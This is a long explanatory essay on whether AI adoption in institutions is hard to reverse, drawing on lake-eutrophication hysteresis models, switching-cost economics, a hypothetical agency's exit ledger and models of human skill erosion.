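# Hysteresis in AI deployment: when removing an entrenched AI system costs more than adopting it, and what regulators can do about it

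## What is hysteresis, and what would count as a case of it in AI?

A system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on its past, so that restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of sudden change across the sciences, traces the term to the physics of magnetised iron, which flips its magnetisation at one field strength as the field rises and at another as it falls. Ecologists later applied the term to lakes, reefs and forests that collapse under pressure and do not recover when the pressure eases.

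The same question arises for AI in institutions. When a hospital, tax office or army hands a task to an AI system, it reorganizes around that system. Staff move to other work, other software comes to rely on the output, and contracts run for years. If the system then turns out to do harm, removing it may or may not require more than undoing the steps that brought it in. Telling which is the case requires distinguishing several similar ideas. The lake illustrates them well because ecologists have described the mechanism with an equation and have argued for decades over whether real lakes follow it.

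### A lake that turns murky and stays murky

Most shallow lakes start out clear, with plants covering the bottom. Fertiliser from farmland and waste water from towns carry in phosphorus, which feeds algae. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the extra phosphorus often barely changes the water for a long time, until, past some level, the lake turns abruptly from clear to murky and the plants largely disappear. Cutting the phosphorus to its level just before the collapse does not bring the plants back, and the water clears only when the phosphorus falls substantially lower.

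This happens because of a feedback loop. Plants on the bottom take up nutrients, hold the mud in place and shelter algae-eating water fleas from fish. This keeps the water clear, which lets in the light the plants need. Without plants, fish eat the water fleas and stir up mud as they dig for food, and the water becomes too dark for new plants to take hold. Ecologists call this bistability, meaning that two different states are stable under the same outside conditions.

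Phosphorus adds a feedback of its own. Part of what enters the lake sinks into the mud, and a murky lake, whose bottom water runs short of oxygen as dead algae rot, releases it again. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, put this recycling at the centre of a model with a single equation ("eutrophication" is the ecologists' word for over-enrichment with nutrients). In the scaled form that Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use, it reads:

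dX/dt = a − bX + X²/(1 + X²)

- X is the amount of phosphorus in the lake's algae. One unit is the amount at which recycling from the mud runs at half its maximum rate.
- dX/dt is the speed at which X changes.
- a is the inflow of phosphorus from outside, as a fraction of the maximum recycling rate.
- b is the strength of the lake's losses relative to its recycling. Phosphorus sinks, flows out or ends up in other organisms.
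- X²/(1 + X²) is the recycling itself. It is close to zero in a clean lake, rises steeply in the middle and levels off at 1.

X is steady when inflow and recycling together balance the losses, that is, when a = bX − X²/(1 + X²). For a lake with b = 0.52, as X increases, the right-hand side rises to a peak of about 0.074 at X = 0.31, falls to a trough of about 0.020 at X = 0.96 and then rises again. (The slope is zero at the peak and trough, which means b = 2X/(1 + X²)².) If the inflow rises slowly from zero, X increases gradually at first. Once the inflow passes the tipping threshold of about 0.074, there is no longer a steady state nearby, and X climbs to about 1.44, more than four times its value at the threshold.

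The lake stays murky as the inflow then falls back to 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. X drops from 0.96 to about 0.04 only when the inflow goes below 0.020. This recovery threshold is roughly a quarter of the inflow that caused the collapse.

At inflows in between, a lake's state depends on its history. At an inflow of 0.05, a lake rests at X = 0.13 if it has never tipped and at X = 1.31 if it has, so you can't tell which state it is in from the inflow alone. The dividing line at this inflow is X = 0.58. A lake that starts below it returns to clear water, and one that starts above it turns murky.

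A lake manager can also restore the lake without cutting the inflow from 0.05 to 0.020, by pushing X itself below the dividing line at 0.58. Scheffer and colleagues report that people have done something like this by removing most of the fish at once, a "shock therapy" that can return a lake to clear water if its nutrient level is not too high. A cut in the inflow need not be permanent either. Mäler and colleagues model a lake with b = 0.6 in which farmers and lake users together would be best off at an inflow of 0.1. If that lake tips, the inflow has to fall to 0.0898 for the water to clear, and can then return to 0.1.

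How wide the gap is, and whether there is one, depends on b.

| b | Tips at an inflow of | Recovers at an inflow of | Kind of lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no jump | no jump | reversible |
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 | hysteretic, narrow gap |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 | hysteretic, wide gap |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | none, even at zero | irreversible |

The recycling curve is never steeper than 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is larger than that, losses always grow faster than recycling as X rises, so each inflow has a single resting point and the lake recovers along the same path it followed as it declined. If b is below 0.5, recycling alone can sustain the murky state. At b = 0.45, for example, a murky lake stays at X = 1.60 with no phosphorus coming in. "Irreversible" here means only that no cut in the inflow will restore the lake. Mäler and colleagues point out that changing b, for instance by releasing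 a certain kind of fish, can still restore it.

The middle rows matter most for what follows. Both lakes show hysteresis, but the manager has to cut the inflow from the tipping point by a manageable 12% in one and by 73% in the other. Knowing that a system is hysteretic is therefore not very useful until someone has measured the gap between its tipping point and its recovery point.

### How often real lakes behave this way

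Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers 3,050 hectares and averages a metre and a half deep, is one of the better measured cases of hysteresis. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) covers more than thirty years of its history. The lake's underwater plants vanished in the late 1960s, when phosphorus exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre, and came back at less than 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus to about a third and began flushing the lake in winter. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up the mud. Plants returned to the shallowest parts some years after a run of severe winters had ended the dominance of one kind of algae. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial fishing removed much of the bream, plants spread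 into deeper water, and zebra mussels, which filter the water, came back. The lake had fully recovered by 1996, seventeen years after the phosphorus cut.

That is a twofold gap, but people helped the lake recover, so 0.10 may not be the level at which it would have recovered by itself. Some of the early figures are also reconstructions. The plant cover of the 1960s, for example, is estimated from counts of the birds that ate the plants. Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect.

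Scheffer and colleagues had already warned that it is hard to prove a system has two stable states. A large, sudden change is not enough, since a system with only one stable state can also respond sharply when conditions pass some level. Finding a feedback is not enough either, because a weak one bends the response curve without creating a second stable state. The best cases combine repeated shifts, a feedback that someone has studied directly, and a model in which that feedback is strong enough to produce two stable states. Controlled experiments would be more conclusive, but they are scarce outside the laboratory. Of the 35 controlled experiments that ecologists had published by 2005, only 21 tested properly for hysteresis, and 13 of those found it.

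In a much wider search in 2020, ecologists pooled 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertiliser, fishing and other pressures on ecosystems, taken from 36 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many earlier ones). In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure, as one would expect. If ecosystems were crossing thresholds, the responses should also spread out beyond a certain pressure, or split into two groups. The spread changed in eight meta-analyses, but the pattern fit a threshold in only three of those. No meta-analysis showed two groups.

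Critics replied the following year that ecosystems tip at different points, so pooling their data blurs the thresholds. The 2020 team's own simulations support this, because with moderate noise its test for two groups missed thresholds that the team had built into the data. The null result therefore does not overturn a well-studied case like Veluwe, but it is evidence against using pooled data to predict where the next system will tip. A survey that pooled hundreds of institutions using AI would have the same weakness.

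Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, re-examined shallow lakes, the textbook example of hysteresis. They gathered 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and compared the nutrients in the water with chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates the amount of algae. They first simulated lakes with one state and lakes with two to see what pattern each would produce. If lakes have only one state, averaging over more years should remove the noise of individual years, so a single line should fit the data better. With two states, the averages should instead separate into two clusters, and the line should fit no better than before.

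It fitted better. In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages, and the data points did not form a second cluster. *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* makes a similar argument for a large global set of lakes. Davidson and colleagues also report that where managers removed fish without reducing nutrients, the water typically turned murky again within five to ten years, whereas a stable clear state would have lasted.

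The data from the 902 lakes are strong evidence against the feedback through plants and fish, at least as a general rule, but they bear less on recycling from the mud. They compare algae with phosphorus *in the water*. That is roughly what X stands for in the model of Carpenter and colleagues, where the hysteresis is between X and the *inflow*. A lake's algae could therefore track its phosphorus perfectly while the phosphorus stayed high for decades after the inflow stopped. Davidson and colleagues have less direct evidence against recycling from the mud. They cite long-term records in which lakes responded gradually to cuts in the inflow, with delays of 10 to 15 years for fish and plants.

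Krueger and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still count shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for two stable states, but they also report the straight-line findings and don't choose between the two. That seems about right. Hysteresis of this kind can happen, and very probably did at Veluwe, but it looks less common than its fame suggests. Anyone who applies the idea to institutions should expect to show it case by case.

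### The same terms for an institution

In a benefits office that uses an AI system to assess claims, for example, the state (the counterpart of X) is how far the office depends on the system for that task. One could measure it as the share of claims that staff could not decide to the usual standard if the system were switched off tomorrow. The number of claims the system currently handles is a poorer measure, since an office may run every claim through AI and still have enough staff who know how to do the work themselves.

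The pressure, which corresponds to the inflow, is the net advantage of using AI. It combines lower cost, faster decisions, instructions from the ministry and the example of other offices, minus the fees, errors and legal risk. The tipping threshold is the net advantage at which the office commits to using the system. The recovery threshold is the lower net advantage at which the office would give it up voluntarily.

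Losses and recycling in the lake also have counterparts in the office. Dependence wears off when contracts expire, software comes up for replacement, or staff keep practising on real claims. It reinforces itself when the office builds further software on the system's output, stops hiring assessors, or lets its existing assessors lose their skills (which may be enough on its own, according to some models). A high b means that dependence wears off quickly. There is no reason to think an institution follows the lake equation in detail, and people, unlike algae, can see a threshold coming, but the equation is useful for asking which quantity someone is talking about.

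One difference between an office and the lake affects what counts as evidence. The pressure on an office to use an AI system can fall below zero, because a government can fine it for continuing, whereas a lake's inflow cannot. With b = 0.45, the lake equation has a recovery threshold at an inflow of about −0.053, which no lake can reach. For an office, the equivalent would be a penalty about as large as the advantage that led it to adopt the system. "Irreversible" in the lake's sense may therefore mean only that the office will not stop using the system unless it is penalized.

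The other difference is that the pressure to adopt AI has rarely fallen, because systems have become more capable every year. An office that still uses AI after five years may do so because the system offers a greater advantage than it did at the start, which would not be hysteresis. Continued use is evidence of hysteresis only if that advantage has fallen back to a level at which the office would not have adopted the system.

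### Four claims that people run together

"It is harder to get out than to get in" can mean at least four things.

Hysteresis can mean that exit costs more than entry. The exit cost is everything an office must spend or lose to stop using the system, including rehiring and retraining, new software, contract penalties and slower decisions during the transition. It excludes compensation for people the system has already harmed, because the office would owe that even if it kept the system. To show that exit costs more, someone would have to add up both costs for the same office, task and scale. Scale matters because an office that tried AI on a hundred claims and now uses it for a hundred thousand will spend more on leaving than it did on the trial, but it also spent more on the expansion than on the trial.

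In the strict sense, hysteresis means that the threshold for adopting a system differs from the threshold for removing it. Removal need not cost more than adoption. Suppose an AI system would cost an office 10 units to install and 2 to remove, and the office plans ten years ahead, assuming the system's yearly advantage stays constant. The office installs the system if the advantage exceeds 1 unit a year. Once it has the system, it removes it only if the system becomes a burden of more than 0.2 units a year. Between an advantage of 1 and a burden of 0.2, the office stays as it is, with or without AI.

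Observing such a gap requires the pressure to adopt to rise and then fall, as it would with a temporary subsidy. If offices that took up AI under the subsidy keep it afterwards, while similar offices that never had the subsidy still decline to buy at the same price, then history explains the difference. But the subsidised offices may simply have learned that the system works, which is a form of dependence on history but not lock-in. Lock-in is a state that persists although a better alternative exists. Showing it requires evidence that the office would be better off without the system and keeps it because leaving is costly or requires others to move at the same time.

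It can mean that recovery is slow, which doesn't require a second threshold. Without the recycling term, X in the lake equation has a single resting point, a/b, for every inflow. If b is small, the lake eventually reaches that point but takes a very long time. Observers who stop early will confuse a slow recovery with a trapped lake. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, according to Meyers of the Australian research agency CSIRO, a treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus from outside by 80%, but by 1981 the lake's oxygen-starved conditions had not reversed because the mud was still releasing phosphorus. Eight years of data are not enough to determine whether the lake was trapped or recovering slowly.

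The pressure may also be slow to fall. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter, who also worked on the lake model, attributes much of the problem to over-enriched soils, which keep releasing nutrients into the water. Similarly, a ministry might tell an office to stop using AI but still set a caseload that the office can meet only with AI. Slow recovery would be established if dependence kept shrinking without further intervention after the pressure was removed. If dependence stays flat for years, that suggests a second stable state but doesn't prove it, because a lake whose inflow is just below the recovery threshold can also change very slowly. With b = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.019, X falls at a rate of only 0.0006 as it passes 0.96.

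Finally, it can mean that return is impossible. Nobody can observe that directly, and a single office that did return would refute the general claim. The strongest evidence would be that something the old way of working needs no longer exists anywhere, such as people who know how to do the job or records that the office stopped keeping. Without such evidence, "impossible" usually means "impossible with the means anyone has tried". In the lake, for example, no cut in the inflow can clear the water, but changing the fish can.

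Of the four claims, the one about thresholds matters most for regulation, because it implies that restoring the old prices and rules will not restore the old practice. The claim about cost matters for deciding who should pay. People regularly use evidence for one claim to support another, most often by treating a large exit bill as proof of permanence.

### Replaced by what, withdrawn by whom

An institution can stop using an AI system in two ways. It can replace the system with another AI system (supplier substitution), or it can have people do the task again (return to human work). If the benefits office drops its vendor and signs with a competitor, the product that did harm may be gone within months, but the office's dependence on AI, which corresponds to X in the lake example, will not have changed.

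So an office that can quickly swap one AI system for another may still be unable to return to human assessors. Conversely, an office whose system is hard to swap because everything around it uses one vendor's formats may still have enough people who could do the work by hand next week. Which kind of reversal matters depends on the harm. If the fault lies in one product, replacing that product fixes it. If the objection is that a machine should not decide such claims, or if all the available products share the fault, only a return to human work will fix the problem, and the relevant exit cost is the cost of that return.

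"Rollback" has a similar double meaning. In a deployment rollback, a regulator, court or government orders an AI system withdrawn or restricted. In a rule rollback, a government repeals, weakens or postpones a rule about AI. A deployment rollback reduces the use of AI, while a rule rollback usually allows more of it. Rules may also show hysteresis. A company that has paid for compliance may keep its procedures after the rule is repealed, and a legislature may find the rule harder to pass a second time.

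The two interact, as the lake model illustrates. With b = 0.52 and an inflow of 0.05, the lake is clear and stable at X = 0.13. If the inflow rises to 0.08 for long enough that X passes the dividing line, and then returns to exactly 0.05, X settles at 1.31. If institutions have thresholds of this kind, a government that suspends a rule on AI for a few years and then reinstates it word for word may find that the rule cannot end a practice it once kept from spreading.

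## Why might leaving an AI system cost more than adopting it?

An office that adopts an AI system pays for the system and also gives up what it would need to work without it, such as trained staff and current manuals. To leave, it has to pay to replace them. Economists have mostly studied a narrower problem, in which a customer changes sellers. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, say that a customer faces a switching cost when changing sellers means repeating an investment that was specific to the current seller.

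Switching costs include learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each seller, and transactional costs, which recur at every switch. Contractual costs, such as a lost loyalty discount, hurt the customer but only transfer money between parties. An office that returns to human work can face all three. It also has to rebuild a workforce, which changing sellers usually doesn't require.

### What an office pays for when it leaves

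Software is the easiest part to measure. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,931 code changes in open-source applications after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired the AI models those applications used. Applications that only sent the model written instructions needed a median of 6 new lines of code. Those that let the model operate other tools needed 63, and those whose developers had trained the model further on their own data needed 693, because that training did not carry over to the new model. In a smaller, hand-checked set, the gap was 7 lines against 224 to 411. Kim did not follow individual applications over time, but an office that starts with simple instructions and gradually builds more around the model is moving toward the kinds of application that needed more new code. Kim also measured only the replacement of one AI model with another, usually from the same provider.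 To return the work to people, programmers would have to build screens and queues for them.

A replacement also needs testing and approval. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. Candidates first had to pass checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Verint then compared their accuracy, style and speed with the old model's, and three assessors graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far to trust the automatic scoring. The main replacement was cheaper and at least as good, and the old instructions worked about as well as any rewritten ones. Verint repeats this process roughly every 12 months, so some of this work comes from keeping AI rather than leaving it. The work increases more with the number of products and regions that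 need approval than with the years the system has been in use. An office returning to human work skips these tests but has to approve a human procedure, possibly without any recent record of how well people did the job.

Unlike the other items, the fees an office still owes under its contract shrink as the contract runs down, then jump when it renews. Sellers can also take the customer's difficulty in leaving into account when they set prices. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods. Supplying the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching sellers costs the customer s. The seller that wins the customer in the first period can charge almost c₂ + s in the second, because switching to a rival that charges c₂ would save the customer nothing. Both sellers expect this, so they cut the first-period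 price to c₁ − s to win the customer. The customer pays the same total as without switching costs, but pays less at first and more later. Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well than this, and that switching costs are more likely to raise prices overall than to lower them.

A vendor that knows an office's switching cost can charge it nearly that much for staying. Switching costs can also weaken the vendor's incentive to fix problems. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor whose customers monitor its AI system, and finds that switching costs limit what customers can do about a bad result, so the vendor has less reason to fix it. The contract may not help either, because AI providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). Farrell and Klemperer cite a study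 of US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to stay with their existing vendor even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it.

The cost of replacing lost records and procedures is harder to estimate. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, reports experts saying that companies often document tasks like bookkeeping poorly and overlook work that appears in no job description. Undocumented knowledge is lost when staff leave, and written procedures go out of date as the rules change, so this cost probably grows every year. Switching suppliers mostly avoids it, unless the old vendor holds data in a form the office cannot transfer.

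Former staff become harder to get back as they find other jobs or retire, but soon after a layoff most seem willing to consider returning. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain by SHL, a company that sells tests for assessing employees. Among people whose employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and only 8% would refuse outright. (An SHL executive told Bussewitz that many people do not want to return, which seems inconsistent with the 8%.) The survey did not measure how many people were actually rehired. Companies do reverse course, though sometimes only partly. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short, but it kept using AI alongside them.

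When people take over work from an AI system, new recruits need training, and returning staff may need practice if their skills have eroded. Switching to another supplier's product also requires some training, but the staff are still there and already know the cases.

Finally, service can fail during the change. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the replacements only after the old model had shut down. Of these late changes, 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. Some of these applications were idle, and developers mentioned no fault in 45% of the late changes, so a late change didn't always mean that service had failed. But some faults went unnoticed, including one in an application for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Returning the work to people is slower, because an office can't hire and train sixty people in a week, however urgent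 the problem.

### A hypothetical agency's ledger

Suppose an agency employs 100 caseworkers at 60,000 a year each. It pays 4 million to install a case-handling system, signs a five-year contract at 1 million a year, and lets 60 caseworkers go. Three years later, it wants people to handle the same volume of work again. All figures here are invented. The table gives one-off costs in millions and includes a change of supplier for comparison.

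| Item | Adopting | Returning to human work | Changing supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Testing and approval | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fees for a system no longer in use | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Records and procedures | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Severance, or hiring | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Training | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Disruption to service | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **6.3** | **7.0** | **3.4** |

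The 2.0 million for training is mostly six months' pay for 60 recruits who cannot yet decide cases alone. The AI system keeps running during those months, so only the fees for the last 18 months of the contract are wasted. When it adopted the system, the agency paid each departing caseworker 20,000 in severance. It also kept all 60 on for three extra months to check the system's work, and their pay for those months is the 0.9 million for disruption.

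Leaving costs 11% more than adoption as a whole and 75% more than the 4 million for installation alone, which is the comparison a newspaper would probably make. If the agency waited for the contract to expire and nothing else changed, leaving would cost 5.5 million, less than adoption did. But waiting would also mean two more years of whatever harm the system does, and the other exit costs would probably grow. Leaving after one year instead of three would mean 3.5 million in wasted fees, though more of the old staff would be available. So the exit cost need not rise steadily with time, and whether it exceeds the entry cost can depend on when the contract expires.

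Changing supplier costs about half as much as removing the AI system. Most of the difference comes from records, hiring and training, which cost 3.4 million for removal and 0.2 million for a change of supplier.

The ledger excludes the salaries of the 60 caseworkers after their training, which come to 3.6 million a year. The AI system saves the agency 2.6 million a year after its fee. That saving is part of the pressure to use AI, and it would be just as strong an incentive for an agency that had never adopted the system. Adding it to the exit cost would make every case where AI is cheaper than people look like "lock-in".

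In *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, Bellanca (2026) explains late exit from AI infrastructure with a theory that hysteresis appears when some of the assets involved are easier to reverse than others. The agency is in this position because its contract ends on a known date, but its lost procedures stay lost until someone rebuilds them. The theory has not yet been tested against data.

### When other offices' choices raise the cost

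An office's choice can also depend on how many others have made the same choice. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-in by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) analyses technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), attributes the improvement to experience, which designers use to make later models more reliable.

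In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each earlier adopter of a technology adds to its value. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the point of no return. Suppose someone who prefers B values it at b and A at a before counting other users, and each earlier adopter adds s. This person will nevertheless choose A once

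n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. If the preference for B is worth 10 and each adopter adds 0.5, A wins for good when it leads by more than 20. From then on everyone chooses A, so the lead grows with each arrival. At a lead of 30, a subsidy of just over 5 would bring the natural supporters of B back to it. At a lead of 100 it would take more than 40. Arthur accordingly concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such an outcome.

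If the competing technologies in Arthur's model are AI and human casework, AI gets better with use, and human casework could get worse as fewer offices do it, for example because colleges drop the training courses. A government that waits would then need a larger subsidy or penalty to change what the next office chooses. But adopters in the model choose once and never reconsider, so it explains why new offices choose what most earlier offices chose, but explains little about what an existing user must pay to leave. Some technologies also lack increasing returns. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive with use as the good dam sites run out.

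### A gap between thresholds without any feedback

Neither a large exit bill nor a crowd is necessary for hysteresis. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit published a model of a firm that can enter a market by paying a one-off cost k, which it can't recover, and can leave by paying a one-off cost l. While active it earns revenue P and has running costs w, both per year. The interest rate is ρ. If the firm expects revenue to stay where it is for ever, the rules are simple:

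- enter when P > w + ρk
- leave when P < w − ρl

A firm faces one-off costs to install or remove a system. Spread out as yearly interest (ρk and ρl), these costs leave a range in which the firm does neither. An office that would pay 10 units to install a system and 2 to remove it has such a range.

For the hypothetical agency at 2.5% interest, the 6.3 million cost of adoption is about 0.16 million a year, and the 7.0 million cost of leaving is about 0.18 million. Suppose the system's errors and appeals also cost the agency money every year. An agency without the system would adopt it if it expected these to cost less than 2.44 million a year. An agency that already had the system would keep it until they cost more than about 2.78 million. Between those two figures, whether the agency uses the system depends on whether it already has it. A shorter planning horizon would widen this range, but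 on these figures the agency keeps the system far more because of the yearly saving than because of the cost of leaving.

Dixit then let revenue drift up and down at random, which gives firms a reason to wait. A firm that delays entering may avoid paying k just before revenue falls, and one that delays leaving may see revenue recover without having to pay k again to return. Firms therefore require higher revenue before entering and tolerate larger losses before leaving. In Dixit's numerical example, running costs are 1 a year, the entry cost is 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5%, and revenue has no trend but typically moves by about 10% a year. The first row below gives the results for this example, and the other rows come from solving the same equations with different costs.

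| Entry cost | Exit cost | Without uncertainty: enters above / leaves below | With uncertainty: enters above / leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.47 / 0.77 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.07 / 0.94 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.10 / 0.90 | 1.56 / 0.65 |

In the first row, the firm could leave for free, but it stays until revenue is 23% below running costs because its owner might want to come back. The model includes no self-reinforcing effects, such as those from other users or fading skills. In the second row, an entry cost equal to only two weeks' running costs still produces a visible gap.

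The third row shows the converse. Without uncertainty, an exit cost equal to four years of running costs lowers the exit threshold by only 10%. An auditor therefore can't infer strong hysteresis, meaning a wide gap between the entry and exit thresholds, from a high exit cost, or rule out a gap because there is no exit cost. The exit cost also raises the entry threshold, from 1.47 to 1.56, because a firm that expects that cost is slower to adopt.

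The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If an agency keeps a poor system because it can't tell what next year's rules or prices will be, a firm government commitment should narrow the gap. Such a commitment would help much less if the agency has lost the people who knew the work.

Uncertainty does not always delay exit. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm running a research project that may or may not produce a discovery. As in Dixit's model, the firm is slow to start, but it may give up sooner than it would without uncertainty, sometimes when it could still expect a profit. An office still trying to get an AI system to work may resemble this firm more than the one in Dixit's model.

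### What makes leaving cheaper

Several developments lower the cost of leaving an AI system, but mainly the cost of changing supplier. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a company writing its own software with AI help depends less on its AI provider than it would on the vendor of a packaged application, because it keeps the code and several providers offer comparable models. Price differences between providers can also be large enough to cover the cost of switching. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

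Lindy is unusual. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already had. Even when a retirement forced developers to act, Kim found that only 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second one. High switching costs could explain these figures, but so could customers' satisfaction with their current providers.

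Common interfaces, which let an application call different providers' models in the same way, should help in principle. Kim concludes that they make repairs smaller but no more timely. The timing result is clear enough, since 70% of the changes in applications with a common interface came after the shutdown, compared with 72% in those without one. The claim about size is weaker. The median change was larger with a common interface (20 lines, compared with 8 without), perhaps because more complicated applications are more likely to use one.

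AI can also do the migration work. An AI coding assistant co-authored 43% of the changes in Kim's data. But the same tools can add to the problem. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) warns that AI-written code may bring in one provider's services before the developers have chosen a provider. Even if AI cut the hypothetical agency's costs for software, testing and approval to zero, changing supplier would cost 44% less, and returning to human work only 21% less. AI might also help with the return to human work by reconstructing old procedures or coaching recruits, but it can't supply sixty experienced caseworkers.

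Falling AI prices make changing supplier more attractive, but they also increase the saving an agency would lose by returning to human work. If rival vendors offered the agency the same service for 0.2 million a year instead of 1 million, it would have a good reason to switch. Returning to human work would then mean giving up a saving of 3.4 million a year instead of 2.6 million.

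## Can the loss of human skill by itself make AI adoption hard to reverse?

The hypothetical agency can treat lost skill as a one-off training cost. But losing skill may also change whether people choose to use AI. Someone who has let AI do a task for a year is worse at the task than before, so the AI looks better by comparison even if it hasn't improved. If this effect is strong enough, people could keep using AI even if stopping involved no contract, software or recruitment costs.

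Several mathematical models from 2026 isolate the effect of skill loss. Most describe a large population of people who do the same kind of task and decide for themselves whether to use AI, which is not how a benefits office works. They can still show whether skill erosion alone is enough to produce hysteresis, and which quantities someone would have to measure to find out whether it does in practice.

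### A population that copies success

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, give each person a skill s between 0 and 1 and two ways to work. In the simplest version:

- Someone who works unaided earns s, so a fully skilled person earns 1.
- Someone who uses AI earns b − cx. Here b is the benefit of AI-assisted work, x is the share of people who use AI, and c is the cost of lost originality. AI-assisted texts and designs resemble one another, so each is worth less when more people produce them.
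- Skill rises toward 1 at the rate ε(1 − s) while a person works unaided, and falls toward 0 at the rate εs while the person uses AI.

From time to time, each person looks at someone else, chosen at random, and may copy that person's way of working. The more the other person earns, the more likely copying is. A few people also switch at random, at a rate m. Nobody plans ahead. The benefit b corresponds to the phosphorus inflow. The question is whether the population returns to unaided work at the same b at which it left.

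If a share x of people uses AI for a long time, average skill settles at 1 − x. The advantage of AI over unaided work is then

(b − cx) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

If c is below 1, each new AI user lowers average skill by more than AI-assisted work loses in originality, so AI becomes more attractive to everyone else. Above 1, each new user makes AI less attractive, and the population settles on a mixture of users and non-users. Skill loss alone is therefore not enough to make adoption hard to reverse where originality matters a great deal. With random switching, two stable states exist exactly when 1 − c > 8m.

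Suppose b = 0.6, c = 0.25 and there is no random switching. When 20% of people use AI, they earn 0.55 while unaided workers earn their average skill of 0.80, so AI use shrinks. When 80% use it, they earn 0.40 while unaided workers earn 0.20, so AI use grows. If AI use starts below about 53%, everyone ends up working unaided and earning 1, and if it starts above that, everyone ends up using AI and earning 0.35. The second outcome is lock-in in the full sense because everyone would be better off in the first.

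With a little random switching (m = 0.002), the population tips into AI use when the benefit rises to about 0.925 and goes back only when it falls to about 0.325, a drop of 65%.

In this model, the penalty for sameness counteracts the effect of skill erosion, and many institutions have no such penalty. An advertising agency loses money when its work looks like everyone else's, but a benefits office is supposed to decide identical claims identically. For work like the benefits office's, the penalty c is probably close to zero, so nothing in the model offsets skill erosion.

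### Why the gap shrinks when people keep their own skill

That calculation assumes that people working unaided are no better than the population average. This is reasonable only if everyone switches between using AI and working unaided so quickly that their skills have no time to diverge. When Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill separately, the people working unaided at any moment have usually been doing so for a while, and AI has to compete with their better-than-average skill.

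The size of the correction depends on ρ, the ratio of how long people stick with a way of working to how long their skills take to adapt. The average skill of unaided workers is 1 − x/(1 + ρ). If half the population uses AI, that is about 0.5 when ρ is close to zero and 0.75 when ρ is 1. The contribution of skill erosion is also divided by 1 + ρ, so the condition for two stable states becomes 1/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m. With c = 0.25, raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowers the left-hand side from 0.75 to 0.25. At ρ = 1, the population switches to AI at a benefit of about 0.96 and switches back at about 0.79, so the benefit has to fall by only 18% to reverse adoption. The gap between the two thresholds disappears when ρ reaches about 2.8.

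For skills that halve in 50 days without practice, ρ is about 0.014 if people reconsider daily and around 1 if their choices last for months. In the model, long commitments protect against this kind of hysteresis because some people keep working without AI and so keep their skills. Institutions commit for years, but an office that has moved its entire caseload to AI has nobody still working unaided, so a long contract doesn't give it this protection.

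Persistence also makes skill more unequal. When 40% of the population uses AI, average skill is 0.6 whatever the value of ρ. At a small ρ, nearly everyone has a skill of about 0.6, but at a ρ of 3, most people are close to either full skill or none. An auditor who measures only the average can't distinguish these populations.

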